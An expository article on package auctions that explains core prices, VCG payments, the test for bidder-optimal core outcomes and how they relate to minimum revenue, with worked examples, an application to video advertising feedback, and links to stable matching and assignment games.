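# Bidder-optimal core outcomes in auctions, and the case for them as the fair division between seller and buyers

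## Package auctions, prices and the core

A package auction, or combinatorial auction, sells several items at once and lets bidders bid on combinations of items as well as on single ones. It suits goods that are worth more together than apart, such as radio licences for neighbouring regions. The auctioneer decides who gets what by finding the compatible bids with the highest total, but there is no single accepted rule for what each winner pays. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, is a widely used test for the prices. An outcome is in the core when no group of bidders could make a deal with the seller that leaves the seller and all of them better off. Usually many outcomes pass this test. A core outcome is bidder-optimal when no other core outcome leaves every bidder at least as well off and some bidder better off. Governments have sold spectrum licences at bidder-optimal core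 prices.

Package auctions spread quickly from the 1990s on. In *Computing Core Payments in Combinatorial Auctions*, Day and Raghavan mention sales of spectrum, purchases of transport on shipping lanes and a proposal to auction airport landing slots. A core-selecting auction always picks a core outcome computed from the bids. In *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) list Australia, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have used such auctions to sell spectrum.

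### Values, payoffs and coalition values

An example from Day and Raghavan's work has two items, A and B, and five bidders who each want one particular package. *Fast Core Pricing for Rich Advertising Auctions* (Hartline, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) uses it to illustrate a pricing algorithm.

| Bidder | Package | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 |
| 2 | B | 100 |
| 3 | A and B together | 60 |
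| 4 | A | 20 |
| 5 | B | 20 |

A bidder's value for a package is the most the bidder would pay for it. The bidder's payoff is that value minus the price, or zero if it wins nothing and pays nothing. Bidders care only about their own payoffs, and none of them runs into a budget limit. The seller is assumed to place no value on the goods, so its payoff is the revenue. For now, let each bid equal the bidder's true value.

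The efficient allocation is the one with the greatest total value. Here A goes to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 160, whereas bidder 3 values the pair at only 60. With many items, finding the efficient allocation is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case, although Prasad and colleagues describe solving it as routine for modern optimisation software.

The same search, restricted to a set S of bidders, gives the coalition value w(S), which is the largest total value the seller can create by allocating the goods only among the bidders in S. In the example, w(N) = 160, where N is the set of all bidders. If only bidders 2 and 4 took part, they would get B and A respectively, so w({2, 4}) = 120. Similarly, w({1, 5}) = 80. For the three losing bidders, w({3, 4, 5}) = 60, since bidder 3's offer for the pair exceeds the 40 that bidders 4 and 5 offer between them.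 A group without the seller can create no value, because the seller owns the goods.

### Paying the bid and paying the VCG price

If each winner paid what it bid, bidders 1 and 2 would pay 60 and 100 when they bid their full values, and the seller would keep the whole 160. But a bidder who expects to pay its bid has reason to bid less than its value, and it must guess the others' bids to decide how much less. Suppose bidder 1 guesses that a bid of 25 will win A and bidder 2 guesses that 30 will win B. Their bids total 55, so bidder 3 wins with its bid of 60, and the sale creates 60 of value instead of the possible 160.

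The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, or VCG auction, gets rid of the guessing. Each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders:

$$p_i = w(N \setminus \{i\}) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x_j^*)$$

Bidder i's VCG price is the total value the other bidders could create without i, w(N∖{i}), minus the value of what they win in the efficient allocation. With a single item, this is the second-price auction, where a bidder who bids 10 against a rival's 8 wins and pays 8. Bidder i's VCG payoff is its own value minus this price. This equals w(N) − w(N∖{i}), the amount by which bidder i raises the total value, also called its marginal contribution.

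In the example, if bidder 1 stays away, A goes to bidder 4 and the total falls from 160 to 120, so bidder 1's payoff is 40 and its price is 20. If bidder 2 stays away, B goes to bidder 5 and the total falls to 80, so bidder 2's payoff is 80 and its price is 20. The losers pay nothing.

Truthful bidding is always a best strategy under this rule. Bidder i's payoff equals its true value for what it wins, plus the reported value of what the others win, minus w(N∖{i}), which its own bid does not affect. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, so when bidder i reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximizes the sum of the first two terms, and no other report can give bidder i a higher payoff. Ausubel and Milgrom give this proof in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* and add a uniqueness result that goes back to Green and Laffont and to Holmström. Under weak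 assumptions, among auctions in which bidders simply report their values, VCG is the only one that is efficient, makes truthful reporting a best strategy whatever the others do, and involves no payments by or to losers, so an auction of this kind with different prices must give up one of these properties.

### The core

VCG prices bring the seller 40 in the example. Bidder 3 offered 60 for the same two items and got nothing. It could offer the seller 50 for both items, which would leave bidder 3 and the seller better off than the auction did.

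The core consists of the payoffs that leave no room for such a proposal. Write π₀ for the seller's payoff and πᵢ for bidder i's. The payoffs must share out the whole of w(N), and no payoff may be negative. For every set S of bidders, the seller and the members of S must together receive at least w(S), since that is what they could create by trading among themselves. Taking this second requirement away from the first leaves a limit on everybody else:

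$$\sum_{i \notin S} \pi_i \le w(N) - w(S)$$

This is the core constraint for S. Together, the bidders outside S can gain at most what they add to the value S could create without them. When S is everyone except bidder i, the constraint caps bidder i's payoff at its VCG payoff. A losing bidder's cap is zero because removing it would not reduce the total value, so its payoff is zero in every core outcome.

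An outcome is in the core if no losing group of bidders offered more in total than the winners pay. Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, make the practical case for this condition. If an outcome is outside the core, the auctioneer has turned down a group that offered more. "Imagine trying to explain such an outcome to the actual seller", they write, or to a sceptical public if the seller is a government.

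A rival group can also include some of the winners. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, point out that a winner who joins such a group will not offer its full value, because it already has a gain to protect. It offers at most its bid for the new package less its current payoff. Suppose the prices in the example were 10 for A and 60 for B. Bidders 2 and 4 could approach the seller together, with bidder 2 keeping B and offering the 60 it already pays, and bidder 4 offering 20 for A. Their total of 80 exceeds the 70 the seller now receives, so these prices fail the core test. Counting bidder 2's whole 100 would wrongly raise the group's offer to 120 and make the winners pay far too much. Bidder 2's payment appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the group's offer requires only that bidder 1 pay at least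 20.

Prasad and colleagues interpret the core constraints as "group VCG prices". Under VCG, each winner pays for the harm it does to the others. The core extends this requirement to groups, so every set of winners must together pay for the harm the set does to the rest.

Ausubel and Milgrom defend the core as a standard of competition with an argument that does not require anybody to leave the auction. In it, several brokers compete to hire the seller and the bidders. Each broker pays wages to the people it hires and keeps the value they create by trading with one another. In equilibrium, no broker loses money, and none could profit by hiring a different team. The wages that meet both conditions are exactly the core payoffs.

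Many cooperative games have an empty core. When three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, for example, any two can take everything, so some pair can improve on any division. An auction with one seller always has a core outcome, because every winner can pay its bid. All bidders' payoffs are then zero and the seller receives w(N). This satisfies every core constraint, since the left side is zero and the right side is never negative. The right side cannot be negative because extra bidders cannot lower the value the seller can create.

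Separate item prices do not have the same guarantee. Suppose three bidders would each pay 10 for a pair of items, one for A and B, one for B and C, and one for A and C. Only one can win, say the bidder for A and B, and C stays unsold at a price of zero. To keep the other two from wanting their pairs at the posted prices, A and B must each cost at least 10. The winner would then pay at least 20 for a package it values at 10, so no item prices work. The core is still not empty, since it contains the outcome in which the winner pays 10 for its package. In *Package Auctions and Exchanges*, Milgrom (2007) describes this situation as typical once some goods are not substitutes, and treats the core as the set of competitive solutions in place of item-price equilibria.

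### The core of the five-bidder example

Five bidders form thirty-two possible sets, counting the empty one, and each set has a constraint. Since bidders 3, 4 and 5 get nothing in the core, we only need to find the payoffs of bidders 1 and 2, and three constraints are enough to determine which payoffs are possible.

| Set S | w(S) | Core constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 120 | π₁ ≤ 40 |
| 1 and 5 | 80 | π₂ ≤ 80 |
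| 3 alone | 60 | π₁ + π₂ ≤ 100 |

The other constraints are looser. For example, bidders 4 and 5 together have a coalition value of 40, which limits π₁ + π₂ to 120, but the constraint for bidder 3 already ensures this.

On a graph with bidder 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and bidder 2's on the vertical, the core is a rectangle 40 wide and 80 high with its upper right corner cut off, which leaves five corners.

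| π₁ | π₂ | Price of A | Price of B | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The lower left corner is the pay-your-bid outcome. Moving up or to the right from there returns money from the seller to a winner. The slice leaves a slanted edge from (40, 60) to (20, 80). Along this edge the two winners share 100 and the seller gets 60, the amount bidder 3 offered, so one winner can gain only at the other's expense. The VCG payoffs, 40 and 80, are at the tip of the missing corner.

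Each winner gets its VCG payoff somewhere in the core, but no core outcome gives both winners theirs. Bidder 1 gets 40 at two of the corners, and bidder 2 gets 80 at two others. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that, in general, a bidder's VCG payoff is the most that any core outcome gives it. The cap rules out anything higher. The payoff is reached in the outcome that gives bidder i its VCG payoff, the seller w(N∖{i}) and everyone else zero. This outcome is in the core. Any set that includes bidder i shares all of w(N) with the seller, because the bidders outside it get zero. A set without bidder i creates at most w(N∖{i}), which the seller already has. In the example, this outcome is the corner with revenue 120 when i is 1 and the corner with revenue 80 when i is 2.

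No bidder earns more in the core than under VCG, so the seller never earns less. When the VCG outcome is outside the core, its revenue (40 in this example) is strictly below the lowest core revenue (60).

### Why VCG prices can fall outside the core

The problem arises because the auctioneer calculates each winner's price separately. Bidder 3 needs both items. To find bidder 1's price, the auctioneer removes bidder 1 but keeps bidder 2's bid of 100 for B. That bid alone keeps bidder 3 from winning, so bidder 1 pays only for displacing bidder 4. Similarly, when the auctioneer removes bidder 2, bidder 1's bid of 60 and bidder 5's bid of 20 keep bidder 3 from winning, so bidder 2 pays only for displacing bidder 5. Neither winner therefore pays for displacing bidder 3, although together they do so.

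Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou (2025), in *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising*, describe VCG and core payoffs as discounts in a pay-your-bid auction. A winner's VCG payoff is the most it could have cut its bid and still won, if no one else changed theirs. The core payoffs are the discounts that several winners could have taken at once without changing the allocation. Bidder 1 alone could have cut its bid to 20 and still won, and so could bidder 2, but if both had done so, their bids would have totalled 40 and bidder 3 would have won. The paper applies this to advertising breaks in online video, where a 30-second break might attract one 30-second advertisement and two 15-second ones, each with a bid of 10. The two short advertisements win. Either one could have bid nothing and still run, so both VCG prices are zero, even though a rival offered 10 for the whole break.

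The five-bidder auction becomes this extreme case if bidders 4 and 5 drop out. No losing bidder then wants a single item, and the VCG prices of A and B both fall to zero, even though bidder 3 still offers 60. In Ausubel and Milgrom's version with two spectrum licences, one bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair, two others would each pay $2 billion for a single licence, and the seller collects nothing. Removing one of the two single-licence bidders raises revenue to $2 billion. This effect rewards shill bids and gives the seller a reason to disqualify bidders. Ausubel and Milgrom show that none of this can happen if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never lowers a bidder's demand for another. The VCG outcome then always lies in the core.

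VCG prices of zero have occurred in a real auction. In 2016–17 the US Federal Communications Commission moved spectrum from television broadcasters to mobile carriers, and used VCG prices in a late stage that decided which frequency blocks each winner received. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar 2026) reports that in the area around DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid $12.2 million between them for the blocks they won, and neither paid anything. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for a block that U.S. Cellular received free, so the government and Dish could both have gained from a separate deal. Requiring a core outcome would have raised revenue only slightly, because payments of about $237,000 are enough to rule out that deal, and the two carriers would still have kept nearly all of the $12.2 million.

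The auctioneer can apply the test only to the bids. If bidder 3 had bid 40 for a pair it really valued at 60, prices of 20 and 20 would have passed the test on the bids but failed it on the true values. Prasad and colleagues therefore distinguish the revealed core, computed from the reports, from the core of the true values. A core-selecting auction guarantees only an outcome in the revealed core. They still think this guarantee is valuable from a regulator's point of view, because no group of bidders can then use its own bids as grounds for a serious complaint about the result.

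## What makes a core outcome bidder-optimal

In the five-bidder example, the core test permits outcomes with any revenue from 60 to 160. Most of these outcomes charge the winners more than the competing bids require, so the auctioneer could lower somebody's price without giving any group grounds for complaint. At a bidder-optimal outcome, no such price cut is possible.

### Definition and existence

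Day and Milgrom compare payoffs bidder by bidder. In their definition, a core outcome with payoffs π is bidder-optimal if no other core outcome π̂ satisfies

$$\hat\pi_i \ge \pi_i \ \text{ for every bidder } i \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\pi_j > \pi_j \ \text{ for at least one bidder } j.$$

The comparison excludes the seller's payoff. Day and Raghavan call bidder-optimal core outcomes bidder-Pareto-optimal and compare only the winners' payoffs. Their definition is equivalent because losing bidders get zero in every core outcome.

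A core outcome is bidder-optimal if any other core outcome that is better for one bidder is worse for another. Every bidder may still prefer some other core outcome.

An auction always has at least one bidder-optimal core outcome. One can be found by starting from any core outcome, such as the one where every winner pays its bid, and raising bidder 1's payoff at the seller's expense as far as the core constraints allow. The same is then done for bidder 2 from the new outcome, and so on for each remaining bidder. Each raise reduces the slack in some constraints and adds slack to none, so a bidder whose payoff has been raised as far as possible cannot gain more later. At the end, no bidder can gain while the other bidders' payoffs stay the same.

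That is enough to make the outcome bidder-optimal. Suppose some other core outcome gave every bidder at least as much and bidder j more. Lower payoffs for the other bidders only loosen the core constraints, so we could raise bidder j alone to that higher payoff and stay in the core. This contradicts what we have just seen, that no bidder can gain alone.

The outcome depends on the order of the list. In the five-bidder example, if bidder 1 goes first it gets 40, and bidder 2 can then get only 60. If bidder 2 goes first it gets 80, leaving 20 for bidder 1.

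### The tight-coalition test

The core usually contains infinitely many outcomes, so nobody can check the definition by comparing one outcome with all the others. There is an equivalent test that looks only at the outcome in hand. A coalition S is tight at an outcome if its core constraint holds with equality:

$$\sum_{i \notin S} \pi_i = w(N) - w(S)$$

Since all payoffs add up to w(N), this is equivalent to the seller and the members of S together receiving exactly w(S), so they have nothing to gain by breaking away. If a bidder outside S paid any less, and nobody else paid more, the seller and the members of S would together receive less than w(S) and would gain by breaking away.

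The test is that **a core outcome is bidder-optimal exactly when, for every bidder, some tight coalition leaves that bidder out.**

Suppose first that every bidder is missing from some tight coalition. Assume, for contradiction, that another core outcome π̂ gives every bidder at least as much as π and gives bidder j more. Take a tight coalition S without j. Under π, the payoffs of the bidders outside S add up to the limit w(N) − w(S). Under π̂ they add up to more, because j gets more and no other bidder gets less, so π̂ breaks the core constraint for S.

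Suppose instead that some bidder j belongs to every tight coalition. Then every coalition without j has slack in its constraint. Let δ be the smallest of these slacks, which is positive because there are finitely many coalitions, and move δ from the seller to bidder j. The constraint of a coalition containing j does not change, because it sums only the payoffs of bidders outside the coalition. For a coalition without j, the left side rises by δ, which is at most its slack. The seller's payoff also stays nonnegative, because the empty coalition excludes j and its constraint keeps the bidders' total at or below w(N). The new outcome is therefore in the core. Bidder j is better off and no other bidder is worse off, so the original outcome was not bidder-optimal.

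Day and Milgrom prove that every bidder-optimal outcome passes this test, and use the result to prove a theorem about equilibrium bidding. Hartline and colleagues base their pricing algorithm on the same observation, that a bidder's payoff can still rise as long as that bidder belongs to every tight coalition.

We only need to check the winners. If bidder j loses, the coalition of all the other bidders is tight, because removing j does not reduce the total value and j's payoff is zero. The coalition N of all bidders is also tight at every core outcome, but it does not help because it leaves no bidder out.

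The test sorts the outcomes of the five-bidder example as follows.

| Payoffs (π₁, π₂) | A tight coalition without bidder 1 | A tight coalition without bidder 2 | Bidder-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | none | no |
| (40, 0) | {2, 4} | none | no |
| (0, 80) | none | {1, 5} | no |
| (40, 60) | {2, 4} | {3} | yes |
| (30, 70) | {3} | {3} | yes |
| (20, 80) | {3} | {1, 5} | yes |

At (40, 0), bidder 1 pays 20 for A and cannot pay less, because bidder 4 offered 20 for it. Bidder 2 pays its full bid of 100 for B. Among the coalitions without bidder 2, {3} has the smallest slack, 60, so the auctioneer can give bidder 2 back 60 and reach (40, 60).

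The bidder-optimal outcomes are exactly those on the slanted edge from (20, 80) to (40, 60). Everywhere on the edge the payoffs add up to 100, so {3}, which leaves out both winners, is tight. Elsewhere in the core the payoffs add up to less than 100, so {3} has slack. Bidder 1 can then gain unless it already gets 40, and bidder 2 can gain unless it already gets 80. The core doesn't allow both payoffs at once, since they add up to 120, so at least one of the two bidders can always gain.

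The prices of A and B run from (40, 20) at one end of the edge to (20, 40) at the other.

### Pareto efficiency and VCG payoffs

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. When the seller counts as one of the parties, every core outcome is Pareto efficient, including the one in which every winner pays its full bid, because core payoffs always add up to w(N), the largest total the goods can produce.

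Bidder-optimality applies the Pareto criterion to the bidders only, so a price cut counts as an improvement even though the seller loses exactly what the bidder gains. Every core outcome creates the same total value, and a bidder-optimal one differs from the others only in how it divides that value.

Day and Milgrom state their results for any group of players that reports strategically, and consider the core outcomes that are Pareto optimal for that group. If the group is the bidders, these are the bidder-optimal outcomes. If it also includes the seller, they are the whole core. If it is the seller alone, the only such outcome is the one in which every winner pays its bid.

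Each VCG payoff limits what one bidder can get in the core, but whether an outcome is bidder-optimal depends on all the bidders' payoffs together. Along the edge of the example, bidder 1 gets its VCG payoff of 40 at one end, and bidder 2 gets its VCG payoff of 80 at the other. At (30, 70) neither does, but the outcome is still bidder-optimal. When the VCG outcome is in the core, it is the only bidder-optimal outcome, because it gives every bidder the most that bidder can get in the core.

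In an example from Hartline and colleagues, bidder 1 values item A at $100, bidder 2 values item B at $100, and bidder 3 values only the pair, at $101. Under VCG the two winners pay $1 each. If both pay $100, the outcome is in the core and Pareto efficient among all the players, but it is not bidder-optimal, because together they pay $99 more than they need to beat bidder 3. Prices of $50 and $51 are bidder-optimal, and so is any other split of $101 in which neither winner pays more than $100.

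### Minimum revenue

In both of these examples, the seller receives the same amount at every bidder-optimal outcome, and this is the least that the core allows. In general, a bidder-optimal outcome need not minimize the seller's revenue, but every minimum-revenue core outcome is bidder-optimal. The seller's revenue and the bidders' total payoff add up to w(N), so a core outcome with the lowest revenue gives the bidders the highest total. Any core outcome that gave every bidder at least as much and one bidder more would have a higher total, which is impossible.

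The converse fails once there are three winners. Take three items and five bidders.

| Bidder | Package | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 |
| 2 | B | 10 |
| 3 | C | 10 |
| 4 | A and B together | 10 |
| 5 | A and C together | 10 |

Bidders 1, 2 and 3 win, and w(N) = 30. Without bidders 1 and 2, the seller could give A and B to bidder 4 and C to bidder 3, for a total value of 20, so π₁ + π₂ is at most 10. Without bidders 1 and 3, the seller could give A and C to bidder 5 and B to bidder 2, again for 20, so π₁ + π₃ is at most 10. All the other core constraints follow from these two and the rule that payoffs cannot be negative.

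Bidder 2 can gain unless π₁ + π₂ = 10, and bidder 3 can gain unless π₁ + π₃ = 10. The bidder-optimal outcomes are therefore those where both sums equal 10. If bidder 1 gets t, bidders 2 and 3 get 10 − t each, for any t from 0 to 10.

| Payoffs (π₁, π₂, π₃) | Prices of A, B and C | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 10) | 10, 0, 0 | 10 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0, 10, 10 | 20 |

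All three rows pass the tight-coalition test with the same two coalitions. Coalition {3, 4} leaves out bidders 1, 2 and 5, and coalition {2, 5} leaves out bidders 1, 3 and 4. But the seller receives twice as much in the last row as in the first.

This is because both losing bidders need item A. If bidder 1 pays 10 for it, that one payment beats both of them. If bidder 1 pays nothing, bidder 2 must pay 10 to beat bidder 4, and bidder 3 must pay 10 to beat bidder 5. Each unit that bidder 1 saves costs the other two winners one unit each. Only the first row minimises revenue, but moving to it from the last row would take away bidder 1's whole gain, so neither outcome is better for all the bidders.

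Adding the two constraints gives 2π₁ + π₂ + π₃ ≤ 20, and every bidder-optimal outcome in this auction reaches the limit of 20. The same argument works in general. For any bidder-optimal outcome, we can add up the core constraints of its tight coalitions. Each bidder's payoff then counts once for every tight coalition that leaves the bidder out, which by the test is at least once. No core outcome can exceed the total on the right side, and this outcome reaches it. So every bidder-optimal outcome maximises a weighted sum of the bidders' payoffs over the core, with a positive weight on each bidder. The minimum-revenue outcomes are those that maximise the sum with equal weights.

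With one or two winners, a core outcome is bidder-optimal exactly when it minimizes the seller's revenue. For two winners, the core caps each winner's payoff and the sum of the two payoffs. At a bidder-optimal outcome, either the sum has reached its cap or both winners have reached their own caps. In both cases the sum is as high as the core allows, so revenue is as low as possible.

The gap can grow with more winners. *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2023) shows that with k ≥ 2 winners, the bidders' total payoff at a bidder-optimal outcome is at least 1/(k − 1) of their total at a minimum-revenue outcome, and that no better guarantee is possible. The three-winner example, with totals of 10 and 20, is a worst case for k = 3.

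Extending the example gives the worst case for any k. Suppose ten winners each bid 10 for an item of their own, and nine losing bidders each bid 10 for a pair containing bidder 1's item and a different one of the other nine. It is bidder-optimal for bidder 1 to pay 10 and the others nothing, which gives the seller 10 out of a total value of 100. It is also bidder-optimal for bidder 1 to pay nothing and the other nine to pay 10 each, which gives the seller 90.

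Day and Raghavan have an example with less extreme numbers. Three winners have VCG prices of 10 each. A losing bidder offers 28 for the items that winners 1 and 2 receive, and another offers 26 for the items that winners 1 and 3 receive. Prices of 16, 12 and 10 keep the outcome in the core and raise 38, while prices of 14, 14 and 12 also keep it in the core but raise 40. Again, both rival offers would displace winner 1, so when it pays 2 less, the other two winners must each pay 2 more.

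When the core is drawn as a geometric shape, the minimum-revenue outcomes are often a flat side of it. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, a study that uses computer search to find pricing rules, calls this side a facet. In the five-bidder example, the slanted edge is both the minimum-revenue set and the bidder-optimal set. In the three-winner example, the minimum-revenue set is a single corner, (0, 10, 10), at one end of the line of bidder-optimal outcomes. An auctioneer who wants one set of prices still has to pick a point, and proposed rules differ on whether to put minimum revenue first.

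### Core payoffs as discounts

Lahaie and colleagues describe core payoffs as discounts on the bids. They prove that a list of discounts is in the core exactly when the winning allocation still has the highest total after any group of bidders takes its discounts at the same time. A bidder takes a discount by lowering all its bids by the same amount, but never below zero. A losing bidder's discount is zero, and a winner's discount cannot exceed its bid.

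To prove one direction, suppose a list of discounts breaks the core constraint for some coalition S. If all the bidders outside S take their discounts, the total of the winning allocation falls from w(N) to less than w(S). The bidders in S have not changed their bids, so the best allocation among them still totals w(S), and the original allocation no longer wins.

For the other direction, suppose the discounts are in the core and the bidders in a group T take theirs. The total of the winning allocation falls by exactly the sum of these discounts. For any other allocation, let D be the members of T whose bids on what they would get in it are no more than their discounts. After the discounts, the members of D bid nothing on it, so its total is the same as if they were absent. The bids of the rest of T on it fall by their full discounts, so its new total is at most w(N∖D) minus those discounts.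 By the core constraint, w(N∖D) is at most w(N) minus the discounts of D. The allocation's new total is therefore at most w(N) minus all the discounts of T, which is the new total of the winning allocation.

On this reading, an outcome is bidder-optimal when no winner can have a larger discount unless another winner takes a smaller one, and a tight coalition appears as a tie between the winning allocation and a rival one. In the five-bidder example, discounts of 40 and 60 leave bidder 1 bidding 20 for A and bidder 2 bidding 40 for B, a total of 60. Bidder 3's bid of 60 for the pair ties with this total, and so does bidder 4's 20 for A combined with bidder 2's 40 for B. Bidder 1 is in neither rival allocation and bidder 2 is not in bidder 3's, so neither winner can take a larger discount while the other's stays the same.

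#### Feedback in advertising auctions

Lahaie and colleagues at Google use these discounts to solve a practical problem. Between 2017 and 2019, display advertising exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions. Advertisers now pay what they bid, so they must work out how far below their value to bid. To help them, several exchanges report a "minimum bid to win" after each auction. With a single advertising slot, the winner learns the second-highest bid and the losers learn the highest.

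An exchange may sell all the advertising slots in an online video's commercial break in one auction. The minimum bid to win then has no obvious meaning. If the exchange tells each winner its VCG discount, and several winners lower their bids by that amount together, they may all lose.

The paper instead proposes sending discounts from the core, choosing a list with the largest total. This gives a minimum-revenue outcome in the core computed from the bids, so the outcome is bidder-optimal. Losing bidders also get advice, in the form of raises. In the five-bidder example, bidder 3 would learn that if it had bid 100 more for the pair, it would at best have tied.

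A third, much more cautious policy covers discounts for winners and raises by losers at the same time, through an extension of the core that the paper calls the bicore. In the 30-second break where two short advertisements beat a long one and all three bid 10, the winners' discounts and the loser's raise can total at most 10. If the exchange tells the losing bidder that it could have raised its bid by 10, the exchange cannot offer the winners any discount.

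The paper compares the policies by simulating bidders who follow the advice round after round. Each winner cuts its bid by a little less than the suggested discount, and each loser raises its bid by a little more than the suggested raise, though never above its value. In the 30-second break, VCG feedback makes the bids cycle. The bids for the two winning short advertisements drop almost to zero, so the long one wins and its bid drops too. The short advertisements' bids then return to 10 and win, and the cycle repeats. With core feedback split evenly, the bids for the two short advertisements each fall to just above 5, still beat the long one's, and stay there.

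The authors then ran the procedure on 10,000 auctions sampled from the logs of an advertising exchange, with three to five bidders each. They treated the logged bids as the bidders' true values, started each bidder at a random bid below its value, and stopped after at most 20 rounds. Efficiency in the table is the value of the final allocation as a percentage of the highest possible value.

| Bidders | Feedback | Bids settled | Bids cycled | Average efficiency |
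|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | VCG | 90.4% | 8.4% | 99.5% |
| 3 | core | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | VCG | 98.4% | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| 4 | core | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | VCG | 99.8% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 5 | core | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |

Core feedback never led to a cycle. VCG feedback did, mostly with three bidders, and by five bidders the two policies were almost indistinguishable. Cycles became rarer with more bidders, but average efficiency at the point of cycling fell from 96% with three bidders to 83% with five. Bicore feedback also avoided cycles but took longer to settle, about seven rounds with three bidders compared with a little over five for core feedback.

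The average efficiency gain is small, so the case for core feedback rests mainly on its stability. The simulated bidders follow the advice mechanically, and the authors say they are not strategic, so the results show little about whether real advertisers would gain by ignoring the advice or by bidding to influence it. The logged bids are probably too low as well, since advertisers in a first-price auction have reason to bid less than their true values.

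The policy also does not determine who gets the savings. In the 30-second break, discounts of 5 and 5 have the same total as discounts of 10 and 0, and both are bidder-optimal. The authors break the tie in favour of the most even split. If the exchange sent 10 and 0 instead, one short advertisement's buyer would learn that it could run the advertisement almost for free, the other buyer would learn that it had nothing to save, and the bids could settle at that split just as well.

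## Markets where one outcome is best for every bidder

In the five-bidder example, the winners disagree about which bidder-optimal outcome the auctioneer should pick, because each pays least where the other pays most. This conflict does not arise in some markets, because one stable outcome gives every bidder the most it can get in any stable outcome. That outcome is then the only bidder-optimal one, since any other stable outcome gives some bidder less and no bidder more. Writers on matching theory, which studies how to pair up the two sides of a market, usually mean this stronger property when they call an outcome "optimal" for one side.

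### Stable matching

Gale and Shapley introduced the property in 1962 for college admissions, where no money changes hands. Applicants and colleges rank each other, and each college has a fixed number of places. An assignment is unstable if some applicant prefers another college and that college prefers this applicant to someone it admitted, because the two could then make the switch on their own. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley 2013, a reprint of the original article) calls a stable assignment optimal if no applicant would do better in any other stable one. It favours the applicants on the view that "the colleges exist for the students rather than the other way around".

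Their procedure, deferred acceptance, finds this assignment. All applicants apply to their first choice. Each college puts the applicants it likes best on a waiting list, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and each college chooses again from its list and the new applicants. When every applicant is on a list or has nowhere left to apply, the colleges admit everyone on their lists.

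The proof of optimality shows that no college ever rejects an applicant whom some stable assignment would send there. Suppose Ann's is the first such rejection. The college's list is then full of applicants it prefers to her, and each of them prefers this college to any other that has not yet rejected them. A stable assignment that sent Ann there would have to send one of these applicants, say Ben, elsewhere. It could not send him to a college that had already rejected him, because Ann's rejection was the first of its kind, so he would go to a college he likes less. Ben and the college that rejected Ann would then prefer each other to their assigned matches, so the assignment would not be stable.

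In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, three men and three women rank each other as marriage partners. The men all have different first choices. Each man's first choice ranks him last, his second choice ranks him second, and his last choice ranks him first. In the three stable matchings, the men all get their first choice, all get their second, or all get their last. The first matching results if the men propose and is best for every man, while the last results if the women propose and is best for every woman.

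Núñez and Rafels add in *A Survey on Assignment Markets* that ranking truthfully is always a best strategy for the men when the procedure gives them their best matching, although a woman in this example could get her first choice by listing only that man.

### Core prices for single-item buyers

Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, bring in money. Each seller owns one house, each buyer wants at most one, and buyers may value the same house differently. Assume that the sellers have no other use for their houses, so a seller's payoff is the price. A large group can do no better than split into trading pairs, so an outcome is in the core as long as no buyer and seller would both gain by trading with each other instead. With πᵢ for buyer i's payoff, pⱼ for the price of house j and vᵢ(j) for buyer i's value for it, this means

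$$\pi_i + p_j \ge v_i(j) \quad \text{for every buyer } i \text{ and house } j,$$

with equality for pairs that trade. No payoff is negative, and a house that stays unsold has a price of zero. If the sellers post these prices, no buyer would gain more from another house than from its own. Shapley and Shubik show that the core outcomes are exactly the competitive ones, in which posted prices lead each buyer to a house that the core assigns to it.

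Suppose buyer 1 values house A at 10 and house B at 6, and buyer 2 values A at 8 and B at 7. The efficient assignment gives A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, for a total value of 17, compared with 14 if they swap houses. Buyer 1 pays at most 10 and buyer 2 at most 7. Buyer 1 does not prefer B as long as A costs at most 4 more than B. Buyer 2 does not prefer A as long as A costs at least 1 more than B.

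| Price of A | Price of B | Payoff of buyer 1 | Payoff of buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Of the two middle rows, buyer 1 prefers the one with prices of 3 and 2, and buyer 2 prefers the one with prices of 4 and 0. Taking the lower price of each house from the two rows gives 3 and 0, which is also in the core and is at least as good for both buyers as either row.

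Taking the lower price of each house from any two lists of core prices always gives another core list. Suppose a house's lower price comes from the second list. Under that list, no buyer preferred this house to their own, and each buyer's own house now costs no more than it did there, so no buyer prefers it now. The same argument applies if the price comes from the first list, and a similar one shows that the higher prices also form a core list. A set with these two properties is a lattice. It has a lowest point, here 1 and 0, which is best for every buyer and worst for every seller, and a highest point, here 10 and 7, which is best for every seller and worst for every buyer. Núñez and Rafels think it unfair in most cases to settle a market at either extreme, and mention the midpoint as a compromise.

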